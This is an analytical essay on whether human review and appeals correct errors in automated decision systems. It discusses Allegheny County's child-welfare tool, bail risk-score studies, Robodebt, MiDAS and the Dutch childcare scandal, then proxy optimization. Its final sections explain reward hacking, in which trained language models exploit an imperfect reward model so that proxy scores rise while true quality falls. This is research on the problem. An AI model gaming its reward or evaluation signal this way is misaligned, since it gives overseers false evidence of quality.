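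Some of the best evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from an accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses administrative records to predict how likely a child is to be removed from home or be the subject of another call. Staff saw a score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of removal was high enough, the tool also labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", which staff could drop only with a supervisor's approval.

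A glitch then caused some database queries to return zeros, so the tool displayed some wrong scores, though most were close to correct. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores for 11,802 calls and compared them with staff decisions. Staff did not follow the display blindly. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the rest. They were about equally likely to investigate calls that should have carried the mandatory label, whatever score the tool displayed.

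The later investigations suggest these were good decisions. In the same 11-to-15 band, the county provided services in more than half of the investigated cases whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of cases that displayed a mandatory label and 57% of those that displayed it by mistake. They overrode the other 43% of mistaken labels, even though each override required approval. Some of the families investigated under a mistaken label may have warranted an investigation for other reasons, since staff investigated about 45% of calls overall.

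This result has two limitations. First, the researchers counted a displayed score as wrong if it differed from what the model should have calculated. Removal from home is itself a proxy for danger to a child, and staff who can spot a miscalculation won't necessarily notice that the proxy is poor. Second, staff seem to have compensated for the glitch case by case without tracing it, so their good judgement, like a successful appeal, protected individual children but left the fault in place. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have detected the glitch if the tool had displayed the inputs behind each score.

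### Lay people and judges with a risk score

Green and Chen ran a controlled experiment with a less encouraging result. They trained a model to predict whether criminal defendants, if released before trial, would be arrested again or fail to appear in court. They then recruited 554 people online and asked each to make the same prediction for 25 real defendants. The control group saw only a short profile of each defendant, while the treatment group also saw the model's score. Courts had released all these defendants, so the researchers knew what each had gone on to do.

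Each prediction received a score of 1 − (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the defendant violated the terms of release and 0 if not. A confident correct prediction scores close to 1 and a confident wrong one close to 0.

| | Average score | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People without the model's score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the model's score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
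| The model alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

The model's advice helped people, but they would have done better by copying it. They departed from it in 59% of predictions, which tended to make those predictions less accurate. Their ratings of the model's accuracy had no significant relationship with its actual accuracy on the cases they saw, and the more confident participants were in their own predictions, the worse they did. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites a similar result from programming, in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

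The participants also used their discretion unevenly by race. When the model's score was higher than participants' unaided estimate, it moved their predictions 26% more strongly for Black defendants than for white defendants. The model did not use race, so this disparity came from how participants responded to its scores.

These were lay people with a few dollars at stake, and judges may behave differently. The most extensive field study that Green and Chen describe examined Kentucky, which in 2011 required judges to consider a risk assessment in every pretrial decision. The assessment recommended immediate release without bail money for 90% of defendants, but the share actually released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then drifted back toward its earlier level. This looks much more like algorithm aversion than automation bias, though judges may also have considered factors the score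 left out, such as public anger if a released defendant committed a crime.

De-Arteaga and colleagues summarize two other studies of courts. In Kentucky, judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants. In Maryland, where clerical mistakes made some sentencing recommendations wrong, judges tended to discount those that were too harsh but follow those that were too lenient for violent offences.

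### When people improve on the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation, where values of 0.2 and 0.5 are considered small and medium.

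People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself (g = −0.23). The result depended heavily on which was better alone. The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems.

One set of experiments in the analysis tested people on two tasks, using the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate at both. People working alone were 81% accurate at identifying birds, and with the AI they reached 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, they were only 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, four points below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

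Human review of a proxy-driven system is not necessarily counterproductive when the model is more accurate than its reviewers, because the model may be more accurate only about the proxy. For example, a model may predict the cost of care far better than any doctor while the doctor is the better judge of need, and the two should be compared on how well they judge need.

Explanations and confidence levels made no significant difference to the combined results, although designers often add them to help reviewers. Kasneci and Kasneci, drawing on experiments up to 2025, also report that users often accept incorrect AI recommendations and that explanations do not reliably prevent this.

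### Why the results differ

Reviewers' access to independent information seems to matter most. Allegheny's staff heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves, so they had the correct data even when the model didn't. Green and Chen's participants saw only the five facts the model used, plus the defendant's race and gender. They had almost nothing to correct the model with, and whatever they added was mostly noise or bias.

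Training and time probably helped too. The Allegheny staff had learned to assess calls before the tool existed, and they had time to inspect the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff hired later would do as well, which is a concern for any institution that expects its reviewers' skills to last. In earlier experiments, people relied more on automated advice when they were short of time or the task was complex.

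The effect of making overrides difficult is harder to assess. Allegheny staff had to persuade a supervisor before they could drop a mandatory case, and the share of such cases investigated rose from 58% to 71% after the tool arrived. Yet staff dropped a third of the cases that displayed the label. In Green and Chen's experiment, people could override freely and did so too often. A little difficulty might therefore improve review by discouraging weak objections, while a lot could make review a formality. None of these studies varied the difficulty while holding everything else constant, so the best level remains unclear. The other explanations also remain uncertain, since De-Arteaga and colleagues could only observe what happened in one county.

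### Signs of real review

A reviewer can sign a decision without having thought about it. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that oversight becomes nominal when reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. An organization can test for this with figures that are fairly easy to collect.

The most direct way to measure human review is to add cases with known mistakes to the normal queue and count how many the reviewers stop. The organization intercepts these cases before they can do harm. The Allegheny glitch was an unplanned version of this test. The catch rate can overstate reviewers' performance if the planted errors are easier to spot than the system's own mistakes.

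Ghanem gives a way to measure this. The analysis concerns AI models that write and check software, but the reasoning applies to any system and reviewer. Let b be the chance that the system makes an error on a given case and t the chance that the reviewer would miss it. If the two are independent within each case, the share of cases that end in an uncaught error is

E[b × t] = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

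where E is the average over cases. The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive when the cases that are hard for the system are also hard for the reviewer.

Suppose half the cases are easy and half are hard. The system is wrong in 2% of easy cases and 18% of hard ones, or 10% overall. The reviewer misses 20% of errors in easy cases and 80% in hard ones, or 50% on average. The share of cases with an uncaught error is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.18 × 0.80 = 7.4%, not the 5% given by multiplying the averages. The reviewer would catch half of any test errors planted evenly across the queue but only 26% of the system's own. Manheim and Homewood's rough estimate, which multiplies coverage, detection and remediation rates, would therefore be too optimistic here if the detection rate came from planted errors. Ghanem adds that a reviewer who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer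 independent of it, which is a reason to have reviewers record a judgement first.

A second check is to compare the override rate with the known error rate. If an audit finds that 10% of outputs are wrong and reviewers change only 2%, they are catching at most a fifth of the errors. An override rate of 10% would be less informative, because reviewers might be changing the wrong cases. It helps to compare how often reviewers override correct and incorrect outputs. It also helps to have reviewers record when they act on a fact the model didn't have, because those overrides don't correct an error in the model.

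A short time per case can show that nobody really reviewed it, but a longer time doesn't prove that somebody did. The typical participant in Green and Chen's study finished the tutorial, two surveys and 25 predictions in 12 minutes, which leaves less than 30 seconds per prediction. That may be enough for a short profile, but not for the hundreds of data elements in an Allegheny case. Time per case should be compared with how long a careful person needs to read the file. Insurers' published response times can't be used for this comparison, because they measure how long the patient waits, which could include hours when nobody looked at the request.

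## Whether the remedies suffice for decision systems today

According to Premise 1, the four remedies keep the errors of today's systems tolerable. Three government benefit systems are a hard test of this premise, because the harm lasted for years even though people could appeal in all three. These cases are notorious failures, so they don't indicate how often the remedies fail. But investigators documented them in enough detail to show where correction broke down.

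### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to identify people it had overpaid in social security. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the system took each person's annual pay from tax office records and spread it evenly across 26 fortnights. If the average was higher than what a person had reported for a fortnight, that person had to prove the reported income was correct or repay the supposed overpayment.

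Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging the earnings over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 per fortnight, so the person seems to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. Robodebt's target was overpaid benefits, and its proxy was a mismatch between average and reported income. This was a poor proxy. *Robo-Debt Illegality* (Carney, 2018) reports that only 7% of such mismatches had led to a debt before Robodebt.

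Lawyers gave the first warning in 2014, before any harm had occurred, when they advised the Department of Social Services that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that an official had intentionally misled the department while the proposal was being prepared.

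By the end of 2016 the system was attracting heavy public criticism, and the government paused it in January 2017. Two independent bodies then disagreed about whether it was lawful. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who heard appeals at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, gave the first of five rulings explaining why it was unlawful. A month later the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the system complied with the law, and the system started up again. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a second official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation.

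People kept appealing, and many won. The tribunal rejected averaging in 424 cases, according to a minister's interview published as the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. The government did not challenge these rulings at the tribunal's second tier, where the cases would have become public. The Royal Commission later found that officials "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions", as The Canberra Times reported. The manager of the appeals branch told the commission that nobody could read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, according to The New Daily (2023). That is true, but a department can pick out the important ones, and neither department involved had a system for doing so.

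The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly after its own Solicitor-General advised that parts of the method were unlawful. By then it had claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). It promised to cancel the debts and refund the money, and it paid A$112 million in a first settlement. In June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments will run from October 2026 to March 2027, and individually assessed ones will start in mid-2028. No settlement can undo the deaths of people who took their own lives while the government was pursuing them.

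### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency opened the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to claimants in October 2013. MiDAS used "logic trees" to look for fraud, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020). Like Robodebt, it relied on averaging. Another of the court's opinions in the same litigation describes how MiDAS spread a claimant's income for a quarter over every week of that quarter, even if the claimant had truthfully reported earning nothing in some of those weeks.

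When the figures disagreed, MiDAS sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. Claimants who dealt with the agency online had 10 days to reply, and those who used paper had 14. Certain answers led to a finding of fraud, and so did failing to reply. The agency was trying to detect deliberate deception, so it was in effect using silence as a proxy for intent.

People had a right to appeal, but two cases described in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) show that this right could give them little protection. Teddy Broe no longer received benefits and had stopped checking the online account where the agency sent its notices. He first appealed in April 2015, nine months after the decision, and the agency took his tax refunds the next month. Grant Bauserman protested a demand for $19,910 in time, but the agency took his tax refund while the protest was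 pending. It withdrew the accusation almost ten months after making it. Both men eventually got their money back.

The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and then reviewed the old ones, including those that nobody had contested. This is the kind of check that appeal statistics can't replace. The results are in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

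| How the agency made the fraud finding | Cases without an appeal | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Together these come to about 44,000 reversals, or 70% of the uncontested findings. Appeals had resolved only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total. Most of the reversed fraud findings involved people who had been overpaid but hadn't meant to deceive anyone.

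The agency refunded more than $20.8 million after the review. Compensation took much longer. Claimants sued in September 2015, and the state argued for years that it owed them no damages. In October 2022 it agreed to pay $20 million, but only to people whose money the agency had first taken on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022). In January 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS opened, a court approved the settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

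### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and settles the exact amount later. For years it interpreted the law to mean that a parent who couldn't prove payment of a small part of the costs lost the right to the whole year's benefit. Such a parent could end up owing tens of thousands of euros.

From 2013 the authority also used a model that scored applications for risk, so that staff could check the riskiest ones. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model learned from past cases and treated non-Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Staff reviewed the high-scoring files, but they could not see why a score was high and so could not check whether the reasons for it were sound.

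In 2014 the authority stopped payments to more than 200 families who used the same childcare agency. An in-house lawyer, Sandra Palmen, advised it in March 2017 to compensate them, but managers disregarded her advice. The national ombudsman criticized the authority's treatment of the families that August. Parents also went to court, but the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019. A parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the following month. The government first thought about 26,000 parents were affected, but it has since recognized more than 40,000 as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000.

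The model was only partly to blame. It influenced whom staff checked, but the legal rule set the size of the debts, and officials chose some groups of parents for investigation without using the model. The appeals also failed differently from Australia's, where the tribunal often ruled correctly and the government ignored it. The Dutch court itself ruled wrongly for years.

### What weak optimization did and didn't do

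All of these systems optimized only weakly. Robodebt did a division and a comparison, MiDAS followed fixed rules, and the Dutch model ranked applications. If weak optimization were enough to make errors correctable, these systems would have been among the easiest to correct. The better record of other systems must therefore depend at least partly on something else, which is a problem for premise 2 if it relies on weak optimization alone.

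The simplicity of Robodebt and MiDAS did help with the repair. Both applied fixed rules to recorded data, so officials could find the affected cases and work out what each person was owed, but only after someone had decided to look.

The failures had more to do with institutions. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney (2026) cites research by Maarten Bouwmeester on why checks fail in automated welfare systems. The causes include secrecy about how the systems work, complicated appeals, a lack of legal aid, and strong political pressure to be strict with claimants. Much better software would not remove these causes.

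### The case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, who ran the bail experiment with Chen, argues that the usual policy response, requiring people to oversee government algorithms, makes matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that the evidence doesn't support their central assumption, that people can do what the policies ask of them. He also argues that the requirement makes a flawed tool look acceptable. An agency can adopt the tool because a person will check its output, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

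MiDAS offers some support, since 44% of the uncontested findings that had gone to an investigator were still wrong. Manheim and Homewood similarly complain that the EU's AI Act assumes without evidence that oversight works. But child-welfare staff in Allegheny County caught many mistaken scores, so human oversight can sometimes work. Green's proposal allows for this. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works, and get public approval of both before they start.

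*Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), by Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, goes further and asks whether many of these systems should exist. By predictive optimization they mean using machine learning to predict people's futures and making decisions about them on that basis. They examined eight prominent examples and raised seven objections:

- An accurate prediction doesn't show which decision would help. Knowing that a defendant may miss a court date doesn't reveal whether jail or a text reminder is the better response.
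- The quantity the model predicts often differs from what the institution cares about, which is the proxy gap.
- The people a model is used on differ from those in its training data.
- Some social outcomes can't be predicted accurately by any method.
- Adjusting the algorithm can't remove the causes of unequal results between groups.
- Giving people a real chance to contest decisions uses up much of the money that automation was meant to save.
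- People change their behaviour in response to the model, as Goodhart's law would suggest.

The paper finds that the objections apply to all eight examples and that redesign doesn't easily remove them. It therefore places the burden of proof on developers and lists questions for them to answer. For instance, a developer would have to explain why the predicted quantity is a fair substitute for the real goal. The public can also use these questions to challenge a system.

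The hospital software had the proxy gap that the paper describes, but changing the label removed most of the measured disparity, so redesign can sometimes help a lot. The critique doesn't cover Robodebt or MiDAS, which used no machine learning and made judgements about the past, so a ban on predictive optimization would have left both in place.

### The case for the remedies

Defenders of the remedies can point out that people found and stopped all three systems, and that the governments repaid much of the money. They can also argue that the remedies worked, often producing the right warnings, but that the people in charge did not heed them. Lawyers warned the Australian and Dutch governments, and the Australian tribunal rejected averaging hundreds of times. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes the Federal Court of Australia as saying that heeding the tribunal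 could have avoided the hardship.

The point about where correction broke down is a good one, but it isn't enough to defend premise 1 as stated. An alarm that managers can ignore for two and a half years doesn't keep the harm tolerable, however accurate it is. Some remedies also gave the wrong signal, since the Australian Ombudsman and the Dutch court both approved practices that turned out to be unlawful or unjust.

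A stronger defence is that people also make many mistakes when they decide without the software. The best-known evidence comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jure Leskovec, Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan. They studied more than 750,000 bail decisions made in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges there were legally required to consider only whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, so the researchers trained a model to predict that.

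The researchers were missing data, because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have appeared in court. To work around this, they used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others, even though their defendants are similar. They had the model select defendants to jail from among those whom lenient judges had released, until it had jailed as many as a strict judge would. The outcomes for all these defendants were known, so the researchers could compare the model's selections with the strict judges' results.

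In a simulation of the whole policy, the model could reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing failures to appear. Judges had released almost half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and more than half of those released then failed to appear. The model could also achieve gains while reducing racial disparities in jailing.

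These improvements are large, so an error-prone system may still be better than what it replaces. But the model acted alone in the simulation, and when Kentucky gave real judges a risk assessment, they mostly decided as they had before. The simulation also measured success by the same outcome the model predicted, so we can learn little from it about cases where the proxy is poor. In Australia, the older process looks better than its replacement because it had turned few mismatches into debts.

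### What the law requires

The oldest of the main European rules is Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which has applied since May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. The exceptions are for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorizes. Under the first two, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. The word "solely" could let an organization avoid the rule by adding a token reviewer. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

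The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including those that assess eligibility for public benefits or credit. Besides the human oversight required by Article 14, providers must collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its life. Organizations that use the system must assign oversight to trained people with real authority, and must suspend the system if they have reason to think it poses a serious enough risk. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date for such uses to 2 December 2027. The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so Robodebt and MiDAS would probably have fallen outside the Act.

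California's privacy regulator has rules on automated decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. Businesses that already use such systems must comply by 1 January 2027. They must tell people about the system beforehand and either let them opt out or let them appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. The rules don't apply if someone who understands the output also considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision, so a signature alone isn't enough. But the rules cover businesses and not state agencies, so they wouldn't have helped people accused by a system like MiDAS.

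### The version of premise 1 that survives

As a general claim, premise 1 is false. It is much easier to defend the narrower claim that the remedies can suffice where the people affected can see the harm, contest it, and recover what they lose, and where someone has to act on evidence of the harm. For example, when a bank wrongly blocks a card payment, the customer notices at once and calls, the bank can release the payment, and it loses business if it doesn't fix the filter.

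Each condition excludes some current systems. Patients passed over by the hospital software couldn't see the harm. Broe couldn't contest his notice because he hadn't read it. A refund years later didn't undo what the debt had done to people already short of money. Simple rules could fix some of this. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government stop collecting a debt while the person disputes it. The same rule in Michigan would have protected Bauserman's tax refund.

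The duty to act is probably the hardest condition to secure. Robodebt's victims received letters, could appeal to a free tribunal and could in principle get their money back, yet the scheme ran for more than four years. The commission recommended that officials bring important tribunal rulings to the head of the department, and that the government consider a body to audit automated decisions. Carney thinks the reforms since then have restored ways to correct individual errors but neglected harm from the system as a whole.

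The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined four Australian agencies in 2024 and found that most had no agency-wide approach to learning from tribunal decisions. That October the Department of Social Services announced, publicly this time, that it would review another group of debts using its own interpretation of the law, although a tribunal ruling in August had cast doubt on its method.

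## How strongly a system optimizes its proxy

Robodebt and MiDAS showed that weak optimization, one of the two conditions in premise 2, doesn't guarantee tolerable errors. It could still limit errors, but whether it does depends on how stronger optimization affects the gap between a proxy and the goal it stands for.

### What optimization strength measures

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, give an exact account of how far a search moves outcomes toward high proxy scores. They start from a probability distribution p over outcomes, which describes what would happen without any search. An optimizer turns p into a new distribution that depends on the proxy, g, and on a number k, the optimizing power. At k = 0 nothing changes. As k increases, the expected proxy score never falls, and as k grows without limit almost all of the probability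 moves to outcomes with scores near the maximum. One optimizer that behaves this way is the Boltzmann optimizer:

new probability of x = p(x) × e^(k·g(x)) ÷ the sum of p(y) × e^(k·g(y)) over all outcomes y

Cross and colleagues describe software that controls two railway switches as two trains approach. People value the four possible outcomes at 0.9 (both trains go straight), 0.7 and 0.4 (one of them turns), and 0 (both turn and crash). The software's proxy gives the first three outcomes the same scores but gives the crash a 1. If all four outcomes are equally likely without search, the chance of a crash is 25%. With the same proxy, the Boltzmann formula gives a 31% chance at optimization strength k = 1, 70% at k = 10 and 99% at k = 50.

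The size of k depends on the units of the proxy, so researchers often measure strength by the *KL divergence*, which is how much the new distribution differs from the old one and is zero when the search changes nothing. For a system that generates n options and keeps the one with the best score, the usual formula is ln n − (n − 1)/n. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this formula in its experiments. The divergence is 1.4 for the best of 10 options and 12.8 for the best of a million.

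How strongly a system optimizes is separate from how accurately it predicts. A lender's model that approves or denies a loan can diverge from a coin toss by at most ln 2, or about 0.7, even if it predicts every repayment perfectly. A crude model that picks from a million options optimizes far more strongly. Training a scoring model takes a lot of optimization, but that optimization reduces the model's prediction errors without changing the outcomes it predicts.

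Selecting from many cases optimizes more strongly than making a single yes-or-no decision. The hospital automatically put forward the top 3% of patients, a divergence of ln(1/0.03), or 3.5. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the average selected patient would score 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, about the same as the best of 50 patients chosen at random. Calling this search "weak" therefore understates it. But the percentile cut-off keeps the strength of selection constant however many patients the hospital has, and the software can only choose among real patients. Cross and colleagues favour a similar cap for powerful AI, suggesting *quantilizers*, which pick from the top fraction of options instead of always taking the best.

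### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four kinds of failure, which often occur together.

- *Regressional*: the proxy equals the target plus some error, so choosing a high score also tends to choose a large error.
- *Extremal*: the search reaches outcomes unlike the ones in which people saw the proxy work. A wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limit, for instance, so its highest readings no longer indicate damage in the usual way.
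- *Causal*: acting on the proxy changes its link to the target. Wind speed is a good guide to where to build a windmill, but a large number of windmills in one place will slow the wind.
- *Adversarial*: other people have their own goals and respond to the measure, as the rat farmers of Hanoi did.

Regressional failure occurs with any imperfect proxy and grows steadily with optimization strength. Extremal failure also depends on optimization strength, but it may not appear until the search reaches unfamiliar cases, and it may then become severe.

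Causal failure depends more on what a system can do than on how strongly it optimizes. Software that only sorts patients can't change the link between their health and their bills. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, David Manheim argues that deployed systems have avoided causal failures because people use their own understanding of cause and effect to choose which actions the systems can take. He expected the failures to appear once systems could act more freely. Strength also matters at that point, since an extreme intervention can work less well than a moderate one.

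Adversarial failure can happen even when the institution hardly optimizes at all. The government of Hanoi only offered a payment, and residents searched for ways to collect it.

A proxy can also be badly wrong before any search begins, as the hospital's was. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point about AI training, where a large error among ordinary outputs is enough for an optimizer to exploit. Weak optimization limits how far a system moves from familiar cases, but it doesn't protect against a proxy that is already wrong about them.

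### Picking the best of many

A simple example shows how much regressional failure reduces the target value of the chosen option. Each option has a target value G and a proxy score M = G + E, where the error E is independent of G. Both G and E are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The system generates n options and picks the one with the highest M.

Since G and E vary equally, each contributes half of any given score on average. An option that scores 4 therefore has an expected target value of 2. The best score rises with n, and the winner's expected target value is always half of it. With a million options, the best score averages 6.9 and the target gain about 3.4. The proxy overstates the gain by a growing amount, but the gain also keeps growing, so stronger optimization is still worthwhile.

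This result depends on the normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare. Suppose instead that errors are heavy-tailed. They are equally likely to be positive or negative, and the chance that an error is larger than t in size is 1/t² for any t of at least 1. Among a million options, the largest positive error is then typically around 700, while the largest target value is still about 5. The winner is almost certain to be the option with the largest positive error. Since errors are independent of the target, the winner's target value is likely to be little better than that of an option picked at random.

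When the winning score m is large, the expected target value is about 3/m, so it falls as the score rises. The table compares the two cases.

| Options | KL divergence | Best score, normal errors | Target gain, normal errors | Target gain, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 0.004 |

When a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a moderate search helps, but a strong one loses nearly all of that benefit. The strong search still does no worse than no search, because the errors are unrelated to the target. It would cause harm only if high proxy scores tended to occur with something bad.

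The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a finding that improvement followed by decline is inevitable for a broad class of methods like this one. The normal case above is an exception, so that finding can't hold for every kind of error. Judging whether more optimization is safe requires knowing how often the proxy is wildly wrong, and average accuracy is a poor guide to that.

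### What experiments have measured

AI developers face this problem when they train language models, often using a *reward model* that learns from comparisons between pairs of answers and then scores new ones. In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when a system optimizes such a score. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, so they could observe both the proxy and its intended target. As optimization moved the system further from its starting point, the gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of that change, and then declined.

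Aouad and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment with newer models to find out how much optimization a given amount of data can support. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then had it choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts.

They also proved an upper limit for a simplified version of the problem, in which answers have normally distributed gold scores:

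gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, only more data, not more search, can raise the limit. The limit rises slowly with data. If p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit from 3.8σ to 5.2σ, so 500 times as much data allows a gain only 37% larger. In the experiments, the highest gold score that each proxy reached followed the predicted curve closely.

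The models behaved much like the normal example, which is fairly reassuring about moderate search. The result is less reassuring about very strong search, because the largest divergence in the best-of-n tests was about 8, and a heavy tail might not show up until a system has examined many more answers.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) show why accuracy is a poor guide to what happens under optimization. They trained language models to write stories, using other models as judges and a larger model trained on readers' votes as the reference. One judge that wrote out its reasoning agreed with the reference on 83% of a fixed set of story pairs, up from 60% before training. The story-writing model that learned from the trained judge reached a rating of 803 but later fell to 501. By then, the model that learned from the untrained judge was at 542.

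The more accurate judge was therefore better for a short training run but worse for a long one. A simpler type of judge that gave only a verdict was less accurate on the fixed pairs but produced better writers in seven of eight matched comparisons. These rankings depend on the reference model, which is itself a proxy for what readers like. A smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

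An outcome audit reviews past decisions, so it measures a proxy's accuracy only on cases the system has already produced. If the system then optimizes the proxy harder, it will produce different cases, and the audit's result may no longer apply.

More capable systems don't always do worse. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) lists earlier findings in both directions, including one in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimized less than one with 1 billion. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents to manage simulated traffic, where the target was short commutes with little acceleration. A proxy that penalized acceleration too lightly did no serious harm. Two other proxies led to bad results that appeared suddenly as the models grew. One penalized lane changes too lightly, and the other rewarded speed instead of short commutes.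 An institution that tested only the smaller models could easily have approved both of these proxies.

### When the proxy leaves something out

Besides random error, a proxy gap can arise when the proxy omits something people care about and the system can sacrifice it to raise the proxy. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) illustrates this with a content recommender whose designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The target is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100.

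Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard, so the designers use revenue plus engagement quality as the proxy. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with low revenue and engagement but plenty of diversity and well-being. If the optimizer raises the first two attributes together and lowers the other two together, it passes through these states:

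| Revenue, engagement quality, diversity, well-being | Proxy | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3, 3, 6.4, 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy works well, because the system gives up a little of what it has plenty of in exchange for what it lacks. After (5, 5, 5, 5), the same trades do harm, but someone watching only the proxy would still see steady progress. The last step is the worst trade, raising the proxy by about 0.14 points while lowering the target by nearly 2.

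Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this pattern holds generally under certain conditions. They consider any fixed proxy that increases with each attribute it includes but omits at least one. If optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the system could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

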